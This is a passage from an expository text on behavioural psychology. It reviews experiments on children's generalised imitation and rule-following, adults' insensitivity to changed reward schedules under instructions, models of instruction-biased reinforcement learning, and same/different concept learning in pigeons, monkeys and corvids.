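Or the adult may in effect have told the child to copy. The experimenter says "Do this" before each action, and most children have learned that adults approve of obedience and disapprove of disobedience. Baer, Peterson and Sherman suggested that the three children they studied were learning the instruction "Do as the experimenter does".

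Baer and Deguchi tested the idea that similarity is itself rewarding in 1985, in an experiment that Paone recounts. Six preschool children sat at five panels, each with a button and a light. When the middle panel lit up green, pressing its button gave the child a chance to copy an action for a reward. When the four outer panels lit up red, the child could choose among four activities, none of which earned a reward: copying an action, making a different movement from the experimenter's, watching the experimenter move, or waiting. Once copying earned rewards on the green trials, four of the six children pressed more for the chance to copy on the red ones. They pressed less when the rewards stopped and more again when the rewards came back. Kymissis and Poulson found much the same for copying sounds.

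These children chose the panel that led to imitation, as one would expect if they had come to value matching the demonstration. Paone points out that another explanation fits equally well. If demonstrations in general have come to prompt copying, a child will choose that panel over the one that leads to doing something different, whether or not she values the resemblance.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Verbal Imitation in Preschool Children*, Brigham and Sherman (1968) rewarded three children for accurately repeating English words but never for repeating Russian ones. The children's Russian became more accurate while the rewards for English continued. When the rewards no longer depended on repeating the English words, accuracy declined in both languages. The improvement in Russian is easier to explain if the children found a close match rewarding than if they merely felt obliged to say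 something when an adult spoke, although practice at listening to and repeating English could also have improved their Russian.

### Whether the children could tell the difference

If children copy unrewarded actions because they can't tell them from rewarded ones, a clear signal should stop the copying. Paone reviews several experiments in which it did. Bandura and Barab had one experimenter demonstrate the rewarded movements and another the unrewarded ones, and four young children with intellectual disabilities copied significantly more of the rewarded ones. Bucher and Bowman placed an orange triangle in front of the child before each unrewarded action, and the children copied fewer of those actions than without it.

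Steinman and Boyce got a more awkward result with four five-year-old girls. The girls readily told rewarded and unrewarded actions apart when each trial offered a choice between the two, but they copied both kinds when they saw only one action per trial.

In *The Social Control of Generalized Imitation*, Steinman (1970) had already found the same pattern with a signal as plain as Bandura and Barab's. Six elementary-school girls learned from two experimenters, one who demonstrated only rewarded actions and one who demonstrated only unrewarded ones. The girls copied both experimenters, although choice trials and special instructions showed clearly that they could tell the two kinds of action apart. When the experimenter told them not to perform the unrewarded imitations, they stopped immediately.

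The girls had little reason to act on what they knew. When there was only one action to copy, a girl who didn't copy it saved a little effort but gained nothing else, and she may have expected the adult to mind. If she could copy a rewarded action instead, copying the unrewarded one meant missing the reward. So a failure to discriminate in such an experiment may only mean that the children had little to gain by discriminating.

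Some children, though, do seem to have had difficulty telling the rewarded actions from the unrewarded ones. Bucher and Bowman also gave the children in their study another task, which was rewarded, as an alternative to copying. When a triangle marked the unrewarded actions, the children turned to this task instead of copying them. Without the triangle, they copied both kinds of action about equally, even though copying an unrewarded one meant missing a reward. The conflict between Bandura and Barab's results and Steinman's is harder to resolve because the two groups of children differed so much. Steinman's schoolgirls probably had far more practice at doing whatever a teacher asked.

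### An instruction to copy

If the children were obeying an adult, their copying should depend on the adult as well as on the rewards. Peterson and Whitehurst (1971), in *A Variable Influencing the Performance of Generalized Imitative Behaviors*, found that children copied less when the experimenter was not there to see them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they copied simply because they enjoyed the match, which would be just as close with the experimenter gone. It is weaker evidence against the other explanations, since the experimenter's absence may also signal that no reward is coming.

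Oliver, in *Nonreinforced imitation in children*, manipulated the children's history of obedience more directly. An adult first rewarded kindergarten children for following a series of instructions unrelated to imitation. Later, the children watched two adults demonstrate actions. One rewarded copying, while the other, who had earlier rewarded the children for obeying, never did. These children copied the adult who never rewarded copying more than did children who had not met that adult before.

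Oliver's second experiment tested whether the children had copied the adult just because they liked someone who had been generous to them. It added a group whom the adult rewarded about as much, but for disobeying. The children rewarded for obedience again copied more than either other group, so pleasant experience with the adult could not explain the effect. The children rewarded for disobedience copied somewhat less than those with no earlier experience, but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because the boys had needed extra training to disobey. A third experiment strengthened the disobedience training and made it the same for boys and girls. This time the difference was significant, and it did not depend on the sex of the child or of the adult.

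In these experiments, a history of obeying or disobeying changed the children's copying, even though that history included no imitation. Copying therefore seems to have belonged to a larger response class, which one might call doing what this adult wants. That fits Skinner's view that people follow statements because doing so has been reinforced. In new cases, a child whose copying is part of obeying the adult may well copy sounds as readily as movements, and stop as soon as the adult says so. A child who has learned only that copying movements brings food should do neither.

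The three children at the mealtimes were closer to the second description, at least to begin with. They did not copy when the experimenter first said "Do this", so they can't already have had a habit of obeying those words, and their copying later rose and fell with the food. If "Do as the experimenter does" describes what they learned, they learned it at the meals. Steinman's girls presumably already followed a similar rule when they arrived, so two children can copy the same unrewarded gesture for different reasons.

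To keep the instruction to copy from overriding other influences, Paone showed children two video demonstrations on each trial with the words "do this, or this", so they could obey by copying either. The actions were seven arm positions, from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. Before training, the children judged whether pairs of positions were the same or different, to check that they could tell them apart. For some children, copying 0 or 30 degrees then earned a dime and copying 180 degrees earned nothing. For others, the rewarded positions were 150 and 180 degrees and the unrewarded one was 0. The positions in between were probes. Paone tested four children and discarded the results of one who often looked away from the screen. The other three copied a probe more often the closer it was to the rewarded positions.

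This looks like similarity-based generalisation, like the gradual decline in a pigeon's responses as the colour of a disc changes, but a simple rule could also produce a gradient. Suppose copying 0 and 30 degrees is rewarded, and a child decides always to copy the smaller angle. Each of the four probes appeared equally often with each of the others, so this child would copy 60 degrees every time it appeared, 90 degrees two thirds of the time, 120 degrees one third of the time and 150 degrees never. The averages for each position would slope smoothly even though she was following an all-or-nothing rule. Only her choices within particular pairs could distinguish the two explanations, because a child guided by similarity should waver most between neighbouring angles.

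### Teaching children to follow rules

A child told "Do this" can see the action demonstrated, but a rule in words has to describe the action, and often a condition for it. Many children with autism have difficulty with such rules. This puts them at some risk, because a warning about a hot stove, for example, is meant to spare a child from learning by touching it. Behaviour analysts have tried to teach rule-following much as Baer and his colleagues taught imitation, by rewarding it in some cases and then testing it in others.

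In two experiments, children with autism learned to respond to simple rules that named a condition and a behaviour, at first in the form "if this, then that", such as "If this is a cup, clap your hands". The experimenter also has to hold up a ball and check that the child keeps her hands still, because a child who claps whenever she hears the word "clap" is not following the rule. The experimenters taught many rules, a method known as multiple exemplar training, hoping the children would learn to respond to what the rules had in common. Every child eventually responded correctly to rules that were not used in training, although the experimenters had to vary the standard procedure for several of them.

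Bradley (2019), in *Rule-Governed Behavior*, used the same method to teach children with autism skills they would need at school. These children also followed untrained examples, in everyday settings and with people they did not know. The change of people matters given Oliver's results, because a stranger's rule should have had less effect if following the rules had depended on a particular adult who had rewarded it.

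Children who had not been following such rules began to follow new ones after they were rewarded for following others, which quite directly supports Skinner's account of why people follow rules. As with the copied head-tap, the rewards do not fully explain what the children did. A child who has never heard "If this is a spoon, stamp your foot" has to pick out the condition, check whether the object in front of her meets it, and keep from stamping if it doesn't. She may know every word and still need to learn how "if" affects the rest of the sentence. The children who needed extra procedures had also been rewarded for following rules, so rewards alone had not been enough to teach them how "if" works.

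## Adults given true and false instructions

Most adults, unlike the children with autism, have followed instructions for years, so psychologists can test what they do when an instruction conflicts with the rewards. They can run the same test on a language model whose rewards conflict with its written rules. If rewards control a person's behaviour, it should change when the rewards change, but it may not if she is following the instruction.

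The experiments vary the schedule of reinforcement, the part of a contingency that sets how many responses, or how much time, must come before a reward. Suppose a student earns points by pressing a button. On one schedule, every eighteenth press earns a point. On another, a press earns a point only if at least six seconds have passed since the previous press. Pressing three times a second earns her ten points a minute on the first schedule but practically none on the second, because every press comes too soon. Pressing once every six seconds earns her about ten points a minute on the second schedule but only one point every 108 seconds on the first. Her speed is therefore a fair guide to the schedule that shaped it, provided nobody has told her how fast to press.

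### After the payoffs change

Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, describe a typical experiment. Two groups earn points by pressing the space bar rapidly. The experimenter tells one group that rapid pressing works, and the other group finds out by trial and error. About halfway through, slow pressing starts to earn points instead. If the instructed group then earns less than the other, psychologists call its behaviour insensitive to the changed contingency.

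Podlesnik and Chase (2006), in *Sensitivity and Strength*, report results from an experiment published in 1981 by Eliot Shimoff, Charles Catania and Byron Matthews. People learned to press slowly, either from instructions or from a schedule that required pauses. The experimenters then dropped the requirement to pause. Instruction made people more likely to carry on as before. Pressing changed in 8 of 20 instructed cases, compared with 10 of 13 uninstructed ones.

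The larger experiments show the same pattern. Kissi and colleagues screened 1,464 records for studies of adults with at least ten people in each group, and found 21. Eleven of these compared an uninstructed group with instructed people who had no psychological problems, and in all eleven the instructed people stuck more closely to what had worked before the change. The reviewers counted only the direction of each result, not its size. They call the evidence preliminary, mainly because none of the eleven studies checked whether people in the uninstructed group were following rules of their own.

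An adult who has earned fifty points by pressing fast has probably told herself that fast pressing works. This would make the uninstructed group more like the instructed one, so it seems more likely to hide an effect of instruction than to create one. But it also means these experiments may compare people who were given a rule with people who made one up, when the theory is about people with and without a rule.

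### Rules people write for themselves

In 1982, Catania, Matthews and Shimoff studied the rules that people make up. Undergraduates earned points, worth money, by pressing two buttons. On the left button, every press had the same chance of making a point available, so pressing faster earned more points. On the right button, points became available after unpredictable intervals, so pressing faster made little difference. Periodically, the students stopped to complete sentences such as "The way to earn points with the left button is to …". The experimenters only collected the guesses of one group, told a second group what to write, and shaped the guesses of a third by awarding points for answers that came closer and closer to, say, "press fast".

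When the experimenters had shaped students' guesses, the students pressed the way they had guessed, even when the schedule would normally have produced the opposite speed. Among students who were told what to write, pressing often had little to do with what they wrote.

One reading is that statements control behaviour better when consequences have shaped them. A simpler one is that the students believed the shaped guesses. A student who is rewarded for writing "press fast" has good reason to think that pressing fast is correct, whereas one who is told to write it may treat it as a formality. Brewer, who explained adult conditioning by people's hypotheses, would presumably have preferred the second reading. On either reading, the sentence influenced the students' pressing more than the points they earned by pressing did.

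However, people do not always act on a correct guess. *Instructional Influence on Human Performance*, a technical report on similar experiments, describes students who wrote down how they thought the points worked. Students usually described the schedule accurately before they adapted their pressing to it, but they often kept pressing in the old way even after an accurate description. Working out the contingency seems to have helped them change, but not to have been enough by itself.

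### Two students who press alike

Skinner had argued that two performances can look identical but have different causes. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986) tested this with more than fifty college students in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*. In two 32-minute sessions, the students pressed a button while two schedules alternated, one rewarding every eighteenth press and the other rewarding presses that followed a six-second wait. The experimenters told some students to press fast, some to press slowly and some to do both, and gave the rest no advice about speed. In a third session, no presses earned points.

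Students who had hardly varied their speed between the two schedules also changed little when the points stopped. Others had pressed fast and slowly at the right times, so by the usual standard the schedules controlled their behaviour. When the points stopped, these students adapted only if the experimenters' instructions could not account for how they had been pressing. Those who had been told about both speeds had collected points at both for an hour, yet their pressing still did not depend on the points the way the uninstructed students' pressing did.

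The third session worked much like a probe, because stopping the points separated the instruction from the schedule. While points were available, both led to the same behaviour, just as heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. It is less clear that the instructed students had failed to learn from the points. They may have noticed that the points had stopped, but carried on because the experimenter had asked them to press that way and had not told them to stop. Steinman's schoolgirls similarly imitated responses even when they knew that doing so earned nothing.

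### What a false instruction costs

A person can follow an outdated instruction without losing any points. Suppose the experimenter says that points depend on the number of presses, when a point actually becomes available once a minute and the next press collects it. Someone who believes the instruction and presses constantly will collect every point within a fraction of a second of its becoming available. She wastes some effort, but she cannot tell from her earnings that the instruction is false. The opposite mistake can also go unnoticed, because a person told to press slowly never presses fast and so never discovers that fast pressing has begun to earn more points.

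In a series of experiments published in 1979, Mark Galizio tested whether people would keep following instructions when doing so lost them money. Participants turned a handle to avoid losing money, and labels told them how often to turn it. The labels were accurate at first. People soon turned the handle at suitable rates, and this control by instructions carried over to a new discrimination. Galizio then made the labels false. When there were no losses to avoid, people kept turning the handle as the labels directed, although they didn't need to turn it at all. They stopped following a false label when following it meant losing money.

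If a label calls for one turn a minute and no losses are due, a person who obeys it turns the handle needlessly but loses no money. But if a loss is due every ten seconds unless she turns the handle, she loses money several times before the first minute is up.

Galizio concluded that following instructions is itself a behaviour maintained or weakened by its consequences. This fits Skinner's account of why people follow rules, and it makes insensitivity seem less peculiar to humans. A person who loses nothing by following a false instruction is like a rat that has had no chance to discover that the lever no longer works. The result does not show that the losses acted as punishment, because a loss is also evidence that the label is wrong, and a participant who was testing hypotheses would have stopped following the label for that reason alone.

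If people are insensitive to a change in schedule because they never experience the drawbacks of what they are doing, they should adapt better when something makes them vary their behavior. Podlesnik and Chase cite several experiments in which they did. In two of them, people told only about a schedule that rewards a fixed number of presses were likely to keep pressing as before when the experimenters switched to a schedule based on time. People who had also been told to press slowly were likely to adapt, presumably because they had tried both speeds and could more easily notice which one suited the new schedule.

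The behavior of Hayes and colleagues' students is hard to explain this way. Those told about both speeds had used both, and they had a whole session to notice that neither earned anything. They may have kept pressing because it took only effort, but they must have encountered the new contingency.

### A longer history of doing as one is told

Podlesnik and Chase suggest that instructed behaviour persists because it is stronger. By adulthood, a person has followed thousands of instructions of all kinds, usually with good results, while an uninstructed participant's behaviour has been reinforced only over a few laboratory sessions. Podlesnik and Chase use an analogy from physics: behaviour with a richer history of reinforcement should slow down less when something disrupts it, just as a heavy object loses less speed than a light one when the same force opposes it.

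In one experiment, students solved simple addition problems on a computer for points worth five cents each, and a point became available every 30 seconds on average. Three students learned the task from its consequences, with minimal instructions. Three others received full instructions, including how often to respond. The experimenters matched each of these rates to the steady rate of one of the first three students, so both members of a pair worked at similar speeds and earned similar amounts. The experimenters then disrupted the work by playing a situation comedy of the student's choice beside the computer. In 14 of the 15 sessions that they could compare, the fully instructed student kept up a larger share of her earlier rate than her partner did.

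This is consistent with a difference in strength, but the explanation may be simpler. The instruction to respond about once every so many seconds stayed on the screen throughout the comedy, so a student who looked back from the television was reminded how fast to work, while her partner was not. The sample was also tiny and unusual. Only six of the 24 people recruited remained after 14 failed to learn a preliminary task in time and four were excluded because television did not distract them.

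Podlesnik and Chase also never changed the schedule, so they could not show that resisting a distraction and ignoring a change in payoffs have the same cause. They acknowledge that varying the rate of reward could test their explanation. If it is right, uninstructed people who earned more should resist the television better, and instructed people who earned less should resist it worse. They also describe an earlier experiment by Wulfert and colleagues that gives some indirect support. People who scored high on a rigidity questionnaire were no different from others while the instructions were accurate, but were more likely to keep following them once they were false. Wulfert and colleagues suggested that a history of compliance produces such rigidity, though a questionnaire cannot show what history a person has had.

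### New puzzles and conflicting rules

An instruction can state a principle, so instructed people might do better on new problems than people who have learned only from feedback on particular ones. A study in the 1990s compared the two directly, using 44 college students and puzzles that involve finding the piece that completes a visual pattern. One group was told whether each answer was right, a second received instructions in useful strategies, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. After four series of puzzles, all the students attempted a fifth without any training, as a test of generalisation.

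The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they learned, how well they solved the new puzzles or how well they kept up the skill. Even the group given neither instruction nor feedback improved, so practice may account for most of the improvement in every group, and with ten to twelve people in a group, only a large difference would have been significant. The result therefore doesn't show that instruction and feedback teach equally well, but it does weaken any confident claim that stating a rule is reliably the better way to prepare people for new cases.

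New cases can also bring two familiar rules into conflict. Ruiz Méndez (2024), in *Toward a Procedure to Study Rule-Governed Choice*, gave eight undergraduates two rules, such as "When the circle is red, press the left chest" and "When the circle is blue, press the right chest". The chests were buttons on a screen. On average, following one rule earned a point every 10 seconds and following the other earned one every 60 seconds. All the students followed both rules almost perfectly, even in some periods when following the 60-second rule earned nothing. After checking that they could recall the rules, Ruiz Méndez showed them the red and blue circles together for the first time.

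The students favoured the chest named in the rule that had earned more. They had no overall preference when neither circle was present, so they had not simply come to like one side of the screen. In a second experiment, Ruiz Méndez repeated the procedure without giving any rules. Once the participants had worked out which chest earned rewards under each colour, they too favoured the one that had earned more when both circles appeared. The history of each colour is enough to explain that choice and may also explain the first result, which makes it harder to conclude that rewards determine how strongly a rule controls behaviour when another rule competes with it.

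Experiments on choice also use "sensitivity" in a different sense, as *The Role of Dispositional Rule-Following and Metaphors About Psychological Flexibility* points out. In research on changed schedules, people are sensitive if they alter their behaviour so as to earn more. In research on choice between two options, sensitivity is the number *a* in an equation called the generalised matching law,

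log(B₁/B₂) = a log(R₁/R₂) + log b,

where B₁ and B₂ are the responses to each option, R₁ and R₂ are the rewards from each, and b is any standing preference for one of them. If one option pays six times as often and there is no standing preference, a person with a = 1 chooses it six times as often, and a person with a = 0.5 only about two and a half times as often. So a low *a* describes a weak response to a difference in payoffs. It need not mean that an instruction is getting in the way.

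### How an instruction can bias an update

In the button-pressing experiments, it is often hard to know what people have learned from the rewards, because they may never try the alternative. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) used a task in which people see the evidence repeatedly, in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*. Participants chose between symbols that paid off with different probabilities, after the experimenters had falsely told them that a particular symbol was the best or the worst. They followed the false information despite what they experienced.

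Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the choices of 103 people in a similar task. Six Japanese characters, which the researchers labelled A to F, appeared in three fixed pairs, and one character in each pair was more likely to be correct. Before starting, participants read that D had "the best chance of being correct", but it was the worse member of its pair. F was just as poor a choice in another pair but was not recommended.

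Over 240 training trials, people chose the better character less than half the time when the alternative was D, and well over half the time when it was F, though they gradually learned to avoid D. They then took a test with new pairings and no feedback, in which D was paired with F for the first time. The two had been rewarded equally often, but the odds of people choosing D were nearly five to one. The false advice had carried over to a comparison that neither the advice nor the training had covered.

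The participants received $20 regardless of how well they did, so following bad advice cost them no money. Galizio might have predicted that they would keep following it. Children and adolescents given this kind of false information estimate the symbols' values more accurately than adults do. This may be because they have a shorter history of following instructions, or because the brain circuits that connect instructions with learning are still maturing.

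A simple model of learning from reward makes it possible to say where the advice might act. The learner keeps an estimate Q of how good each symbol is, and after each choice she adjusts it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

Here r is 1 if the choice was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the amount by which the outcome was better or worse than expected. Doll and colleagues proposed that an instruction distorts this update for the symbol it recommends. Outcomes that agree with the instruction count for more, and outcomes that contradict it count for less:

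after a correct outcome: Q ← Q + αg(1 − Q)

after an incorrect outcome: Q ← Q + (α/l)(0 − Q)

The numbers g and l are at least 1, and larger values mean more bias. With a learning rate of 0.2 and g and l both equal to 2, a success moves the estimate at a rate of 0.4 and a failure at a rate of 0.1. For both learners below, the estimate starts at 0.5 and D succeeds twice in six trials.

| Trial | Outcome for D | Q without bias | Q with bias |
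| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Incorrect | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Incorrect | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Incorrect | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 5 | Correct | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Incorrect | 0.37 | 0.65 |

The unbiased learner ends up close to the true rate of one in three. The biased learner has seen the same failures and thinks that D is correct about two times in three. More trials will not put this right. If a symbol succeeds with probability p, the biased estimate hovers around the value at which the average upward and downward adjustments cancel out,

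Q\* = pαg / (pαg + (1 − p)α/l),

which is again two thirds in this example. Someone who learns like this can meet the contrary evidence indefinitely without being corrected, which the absence of any contact with the cost could not explain.

The advice might instead leave the estimates alone and act only on the choice. In that case the learner knows that D is poor but adds a bonus, ρ, to its value whenever she has to decide. The probability that she picks D over C is then

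P(D) = exp((Q_D + ρ)/β) / [exp((Q_D + ρ)/β) + exp(Q_C/β)],

where β sets how random her choices are. Suppose that she has correctly learned Q_C = 0.6 and Q_D = 0.4, and that β is 0.2. Without a bonus she picks D about 27% of the time, and with a bonus of 0.3 about 62% of the time.

Doll and colleagues described two possible brain circuits that correspond to these ideas. In one, the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus, which hold the instruction, mistrain the striatum, a region deep in the brain that learns from reward. In the other, the striatum learns the true payoffs and the instruction overrides it at the moment of choice. Both circuits reproduced the main behaviour, but the best-fitting of their more abstract models favoured mistraining. Tardiff and colleagues introduced a model that adds a fixed bonus at the moment of choice, and it fitted their data better than the biased update. It also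 better matches the start of training, because participants chose D too often from the first block of trials. In their version of the biased update, every symbol begins at 0.5, so the model learner has no preference for D until some outcomes have come in.

Tardiff and colleagues also passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the prefrontal cortex while people learned. Between the first and second blocks, people who received a sham treatment began to unlearn the false advice, but those who received a current meant to excite the region did not. The groups differed only at that early stage, and a current in the opposite direction had no effect. This supports a role for the prefrontal cortex, but it doesn't distinguish between the two circuits because both include that region.

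The two accounts imply different outcomes if the experimenter admitted, after training, that the advice was false. A person who had only been adding a bonus to D could drop it and choose well at once, because their estimates had been right all along, but a person whose updates had been biased would still overvalue D and would need new experience to unlearn it.

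## Animals taught "same" and "different"

It is often hard to tell whether an adult in an experiment is responding to the rewards, the experimenter's instructions or a rule she has put into words herself. A pigeon can rely only on the rewards, and an experimenter can count how many instances of a rule it has met. "Same or different?" suits such experiments because any two pictures are either the same or different, however unfamiliar they are.

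### Two pictures and a white rectangle

Between 2002 and 2006, Jeffrey Katz, Anthony Wright and their colleagues published experiments in which rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys and pigeons had to judge whether two pictures were the same or different. *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Goodman, 2011) describes the pigeons' version. A travel photograph appears on a screen, and the pigeon pecks it 20 times. A second picture then appears below it, with a white rectangle to one side. The pigeon gets grain for pecking the lower picture if the two pictures are the same, or the rectangle if they are different.

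A set of *n* pictures makes *n* "same" pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) "different" ones. Eight pictures therefore make only 64 pairs, and a pigeon that memorised the right response to every pair would earn as much grain as one that compared the pictures. To find out what the animals had learned, the researchers mixed 60 pairs of new pictures in with 540 familiar pairs over six sessions. These trials were not strictly probes, because a correct response to a new pair still earned food. But the food came too late to affect that response, and each new picture appeared on only one trial.

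The researchers then doubled the training set to 16 pictures, trained the animal until it was doing well, and kept doubling the set in this way, up to 1,024 pictures for the pigeons. They tested with new pictures after nearly every step. Other pigeons trained on only the first eight pictures throughout. Some of these took all the same tests and some took only the last one, but none transferred what they had learned to the new pictures. So neither the extra practice nor the food on test trials can explain why the first group improved.

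### From 8 pictures to 256

After training on eight pictures, the monkeys and pigeons were right about new ones 50% of the time, no better than chance. As the training set grew, they improved until they were as accurate with new pictures as with familiar ones. The researchers call this full concept learning, although the animals were only about 80–85% correct on the training pictures. *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) compares these results with those of two members of the crow family, Clark's nutcrackers and black-billed magpies, on the same task.

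| Species | New pictures, after training on 8 | Training set at which new pictures were no harder than old ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% correct (chance) | 128 |
| Pigeons | 50% correct (chance) | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% correct | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Above chance | 128 |

In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015), the birds' accuracy with new pictures rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of pictures in the training set. Each doubling of the set improved accuracy by about the same amount, so adding 8 pictures to a set of 8 helped about as much as adding 64 to a set of 64.

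Nutcrackers hide thousands of pine seeds and find them again months later, and the researchers had thought this might explain why the birds did well early on. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* counts against that idea, because magpies depend less on hidden food and did just as well.

### The cost of starting small

The pigeons may have needed 256 pictures partly because starting with only eight had made the larger sets less useful to them. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, started new groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The pigeons that started on 32 did better with new pictures than pigeons that had worked up to 32 from eight. Those that started on 64 or 1,024 did as well with new pictures as with their training pictures at the first test.

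Starting with a small set of pictures hurt transfer through several doublings of the set, but not permanently. In *Training with Different Initial Set Sizes and Same/Different Concept Learning in Pigeons*, a conference presentation, groups that had started on larger sets transferred better when compared at the same set size. By the end of training, though, every group was about 80% correct with new pictures, including the one that had started on eight.

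Nakamura and colleagues also point out that pigeons started on 32 or 64 pictures transferred as well as monkeys did at those set sizes. This does not show that the two species are equally able, because the monkeys had started on eight pictures. If a small first set limits transfer in monkeys too, monkeys started on 32 would do better still.

Returning to a small training set can also reduce transfer that animals have already achieved. In *Domain is a Moving Target for Relational Learning*, Katz, Sturz and Wright (2010) took six pigeons that had reached full transfer with 1,024 pictures and put them back on their original eight. Accuracy on those eight rose by about nine percentage points, to 93.6%, while accuracy with new pictures fell by about nine, to 75.8%. Accuracy with new pictures then stayed at that level through four rounds of training and testing over more than a month. The pigeons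 had evidently kept much of what they had learned, but they applied it less reliably to pictures outside the set that currently earned them food.

### A nearer match or a learned relation

The effect of set size has two possible explanations. When an animal has trained on more pictures, a new picture is more likely to resemble one of them, so better transfer might be similarity-based generalisation. Alternatively, a larger set might make the pairs harder to memorise without making the relation harder to learn.

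*Generalization hypothesis of abstract-concept learning* (2007), a meta-analysis by Wright and Katz, used the amount of training the animals needed to compare these explanations. An animal that has to learn the pairs should need more training as the set of pictures grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures. An animal learning the relation might need less. The monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures and fewer to learn each larger set. The results favoured relation learning even when the assumptions of the similarity account were greatly relaxed.

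Those animals already knew half the pictures in each larger set, so pigeons that began with a large set provide better evidence. Goodman reports that these pigeons needed an average of 7,250 trials to learn the task with 1,024 pictures, roughly twice as many as eight pictures required. But 1,024 pictures make 1,048,576 pairs, 16,384 times as many as eight do. The pigeons learned the task before they could have seen 1% of the pairs.

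Zentall, Peng and Mueller (2022), in *Pigeons learn two matching tasks, two nonmatching tasks, or one of each*, still think that similarity to the training pictures is hard to rule out as an explanation for accuracy with new ones. A new photograph of a flower may resemble a flower from training, or just share a patch of colour with it. The number of pairs does not fully settle this, since an animal might learn about kinds of picture, and 20 kinds would make only 400 kinds of pair. But such an animal should tend to mistake two different flowers for the same picture. People's ratings of how closely the new pictures resembled the training ones had little or no correlation with the animals' accuracy, which also counts against similarity, although pigeons may notice likenesses that people don't.

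Zentall and Hogan had avoided the problem in 1976, using only two training shapes. They taught some pigeons to choose whichever of a circle and a plus sign matched a sample, and others to choose the one that didn't. They then replaced the shapes with red and green. Pigeons whose task stayed the same learned it with the colours faster than pigeons whose task had changed, and a likeness between the shapes and the colours can't have helped them.

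Something about the relation had carried over, but pigeons trained with so few stimuli don't seem to rely on it much. In a 2022 experiment, Zentall and colleagues taught pigeons two tasks at once, one with red and green and the other with yellow and blue. One group had two matching tasks, another had two non-matching tasks, and the third had one of each. Pigeons guided by the relation should have found the mixture confusing, but all three groups learned at about the same rate.

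Animals may also learn something between memorised pairs and a general relation. Katz and colleagues describe pigeons and monkeys that trained on half of the pairs that eight pictures can make. The animals responded correctly to the other half and to inverted versions of the pictures, but failed with new pictures. Memorised pairs cannot explain their successes. Katz and colleagues propose that the animals compared the two pictures, but could do so only with pictures like those in the training set. On this account, a larger set widens the range of pictures the animals can compare, which would explain why transfer improved gradually rather than suddenly. It would also mean that an animal that fails with new pictures may still have learned more than a list of pairs.

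### Have I just seen this?

A pigeon might do well on this task without comparing the pictures. It has just pecked the upper picture 20 times, so it could peck the lower one if it looks familiar and the rectangle if it doesn't. The psychologist David Premack was among those who raised this objection.

Familiarity could even explain the effect of set size. With eight pictures, the lower picture on a "different" trial has nearly a one in five chance of having appeared on the previous trial, so familiarity is a poor guide. With 1,024 pictures, the chance is about one in 700. An animal trained with a large set would therefore earn rewards by relying on familiarity, and this habit would work perfectly with new pictures, because a new lower picture can look familiar only if it matches the upper one.

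*Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006) reports a direct test in which pigeons no longer had to peck the upper picture first, so they had no chance to become familiar with it before they saw the lower one. They still did as well with new pictures as with old ones. The capuchin monkeys, which had never had to touch the upper picture first, also reached full transfer.

Another worry is that two identical pictures on one screen might form a pattern that an animal can recognise. To address this, the same researchers showed the pictures one at a time, up to 30 seconds apart, and again found full transfer. The pigeons may have used the pattern when the pictures appeared together and familiarity when they didn't, but they would have had to change methods without becoming less accurate.

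However, Wright, Kelly and Katz (2021) report in *Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* that when there was a delay between the two pictures, animals made more mistakes if the second picture had appeared on an earlier trial. Pigeons had more trouble after a ten-second delay than after a one-second delay, but the length of the delay made little or no difference to rhesus monkeys. Katz and colleagues suggest that this interference may be part of the problem with small training sets. A pigeon that sees the same eight pictures over and over must learn to ignore having seen them recently, and its way of doing so may not work with new pictures.

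### Changing the rewards and changing the question

If "same" pairs form a response class for a pigeon, its responses to new pairs should change when the rewards for familiar pairs do. Goodman trained four experienced pigeons with the responses swapped, so that they had to peck the rectangle for "same" and the lower picture for "different", and then switched the rewards back and forth. In the first session after a switch, the pigeons were right only about 32% of the time because they mostly kept to the old responses. Their accuracy in these sessions had not improved after eight switches, whereas most adults would presumably have adjusted at once if told about the change. But after a dozen switches the pigeons responded as accurately to new pictures as to familiar ones, so their responses had changed even to pictures that had never earned them a reward.

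Gentner, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning same and different relations*, doubt that most species have an abstract idea of sameness. They write that pigeons fail the two-picture task, but pigeons trained on 256 pictures passed it. Their better evidence comes from a harder task, in which an animal sees a matching pair, such as two apples, and has to choose another matching pair, such as two shoes, over a shoe and a cup. Rhesus monkeys that had passed a same/different task were still guessing at this one after more than 10,000 trials. Of five chimpanzees, the four that had already learned symbols for "same" and "different" passed within 96 trials, and the fifth had not passed after 128. Symbols may not be essential, since two crows and two parrots have also passed after long training on other matching tasks. Still, an animal can evidently sort any new pair correctly without being able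 to use the same relation in a different task.

Ducklings pick up the relation without any food. In a 2016 experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik that Wright and Kelly discuss, newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with a pair of moving objects that were either identical or different. They later preferred to follow a new pair with the same relation. The title of Zentall (2021), *Sameness may be a natural concept that does not require learning*, suggests that animals may not have to be taught sameness. Imprinting is a special kind of learning, so the duckling experiment doesn't show whether this is true of pigeons or monkeys. If Zentall is right, the thousands of rewarded trials taught the animals that sameness earned the food. Training with eight pictures would teach this badly, because animals could earn just as much food by remembering the pairs.

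### Varying the number of tasks for a network

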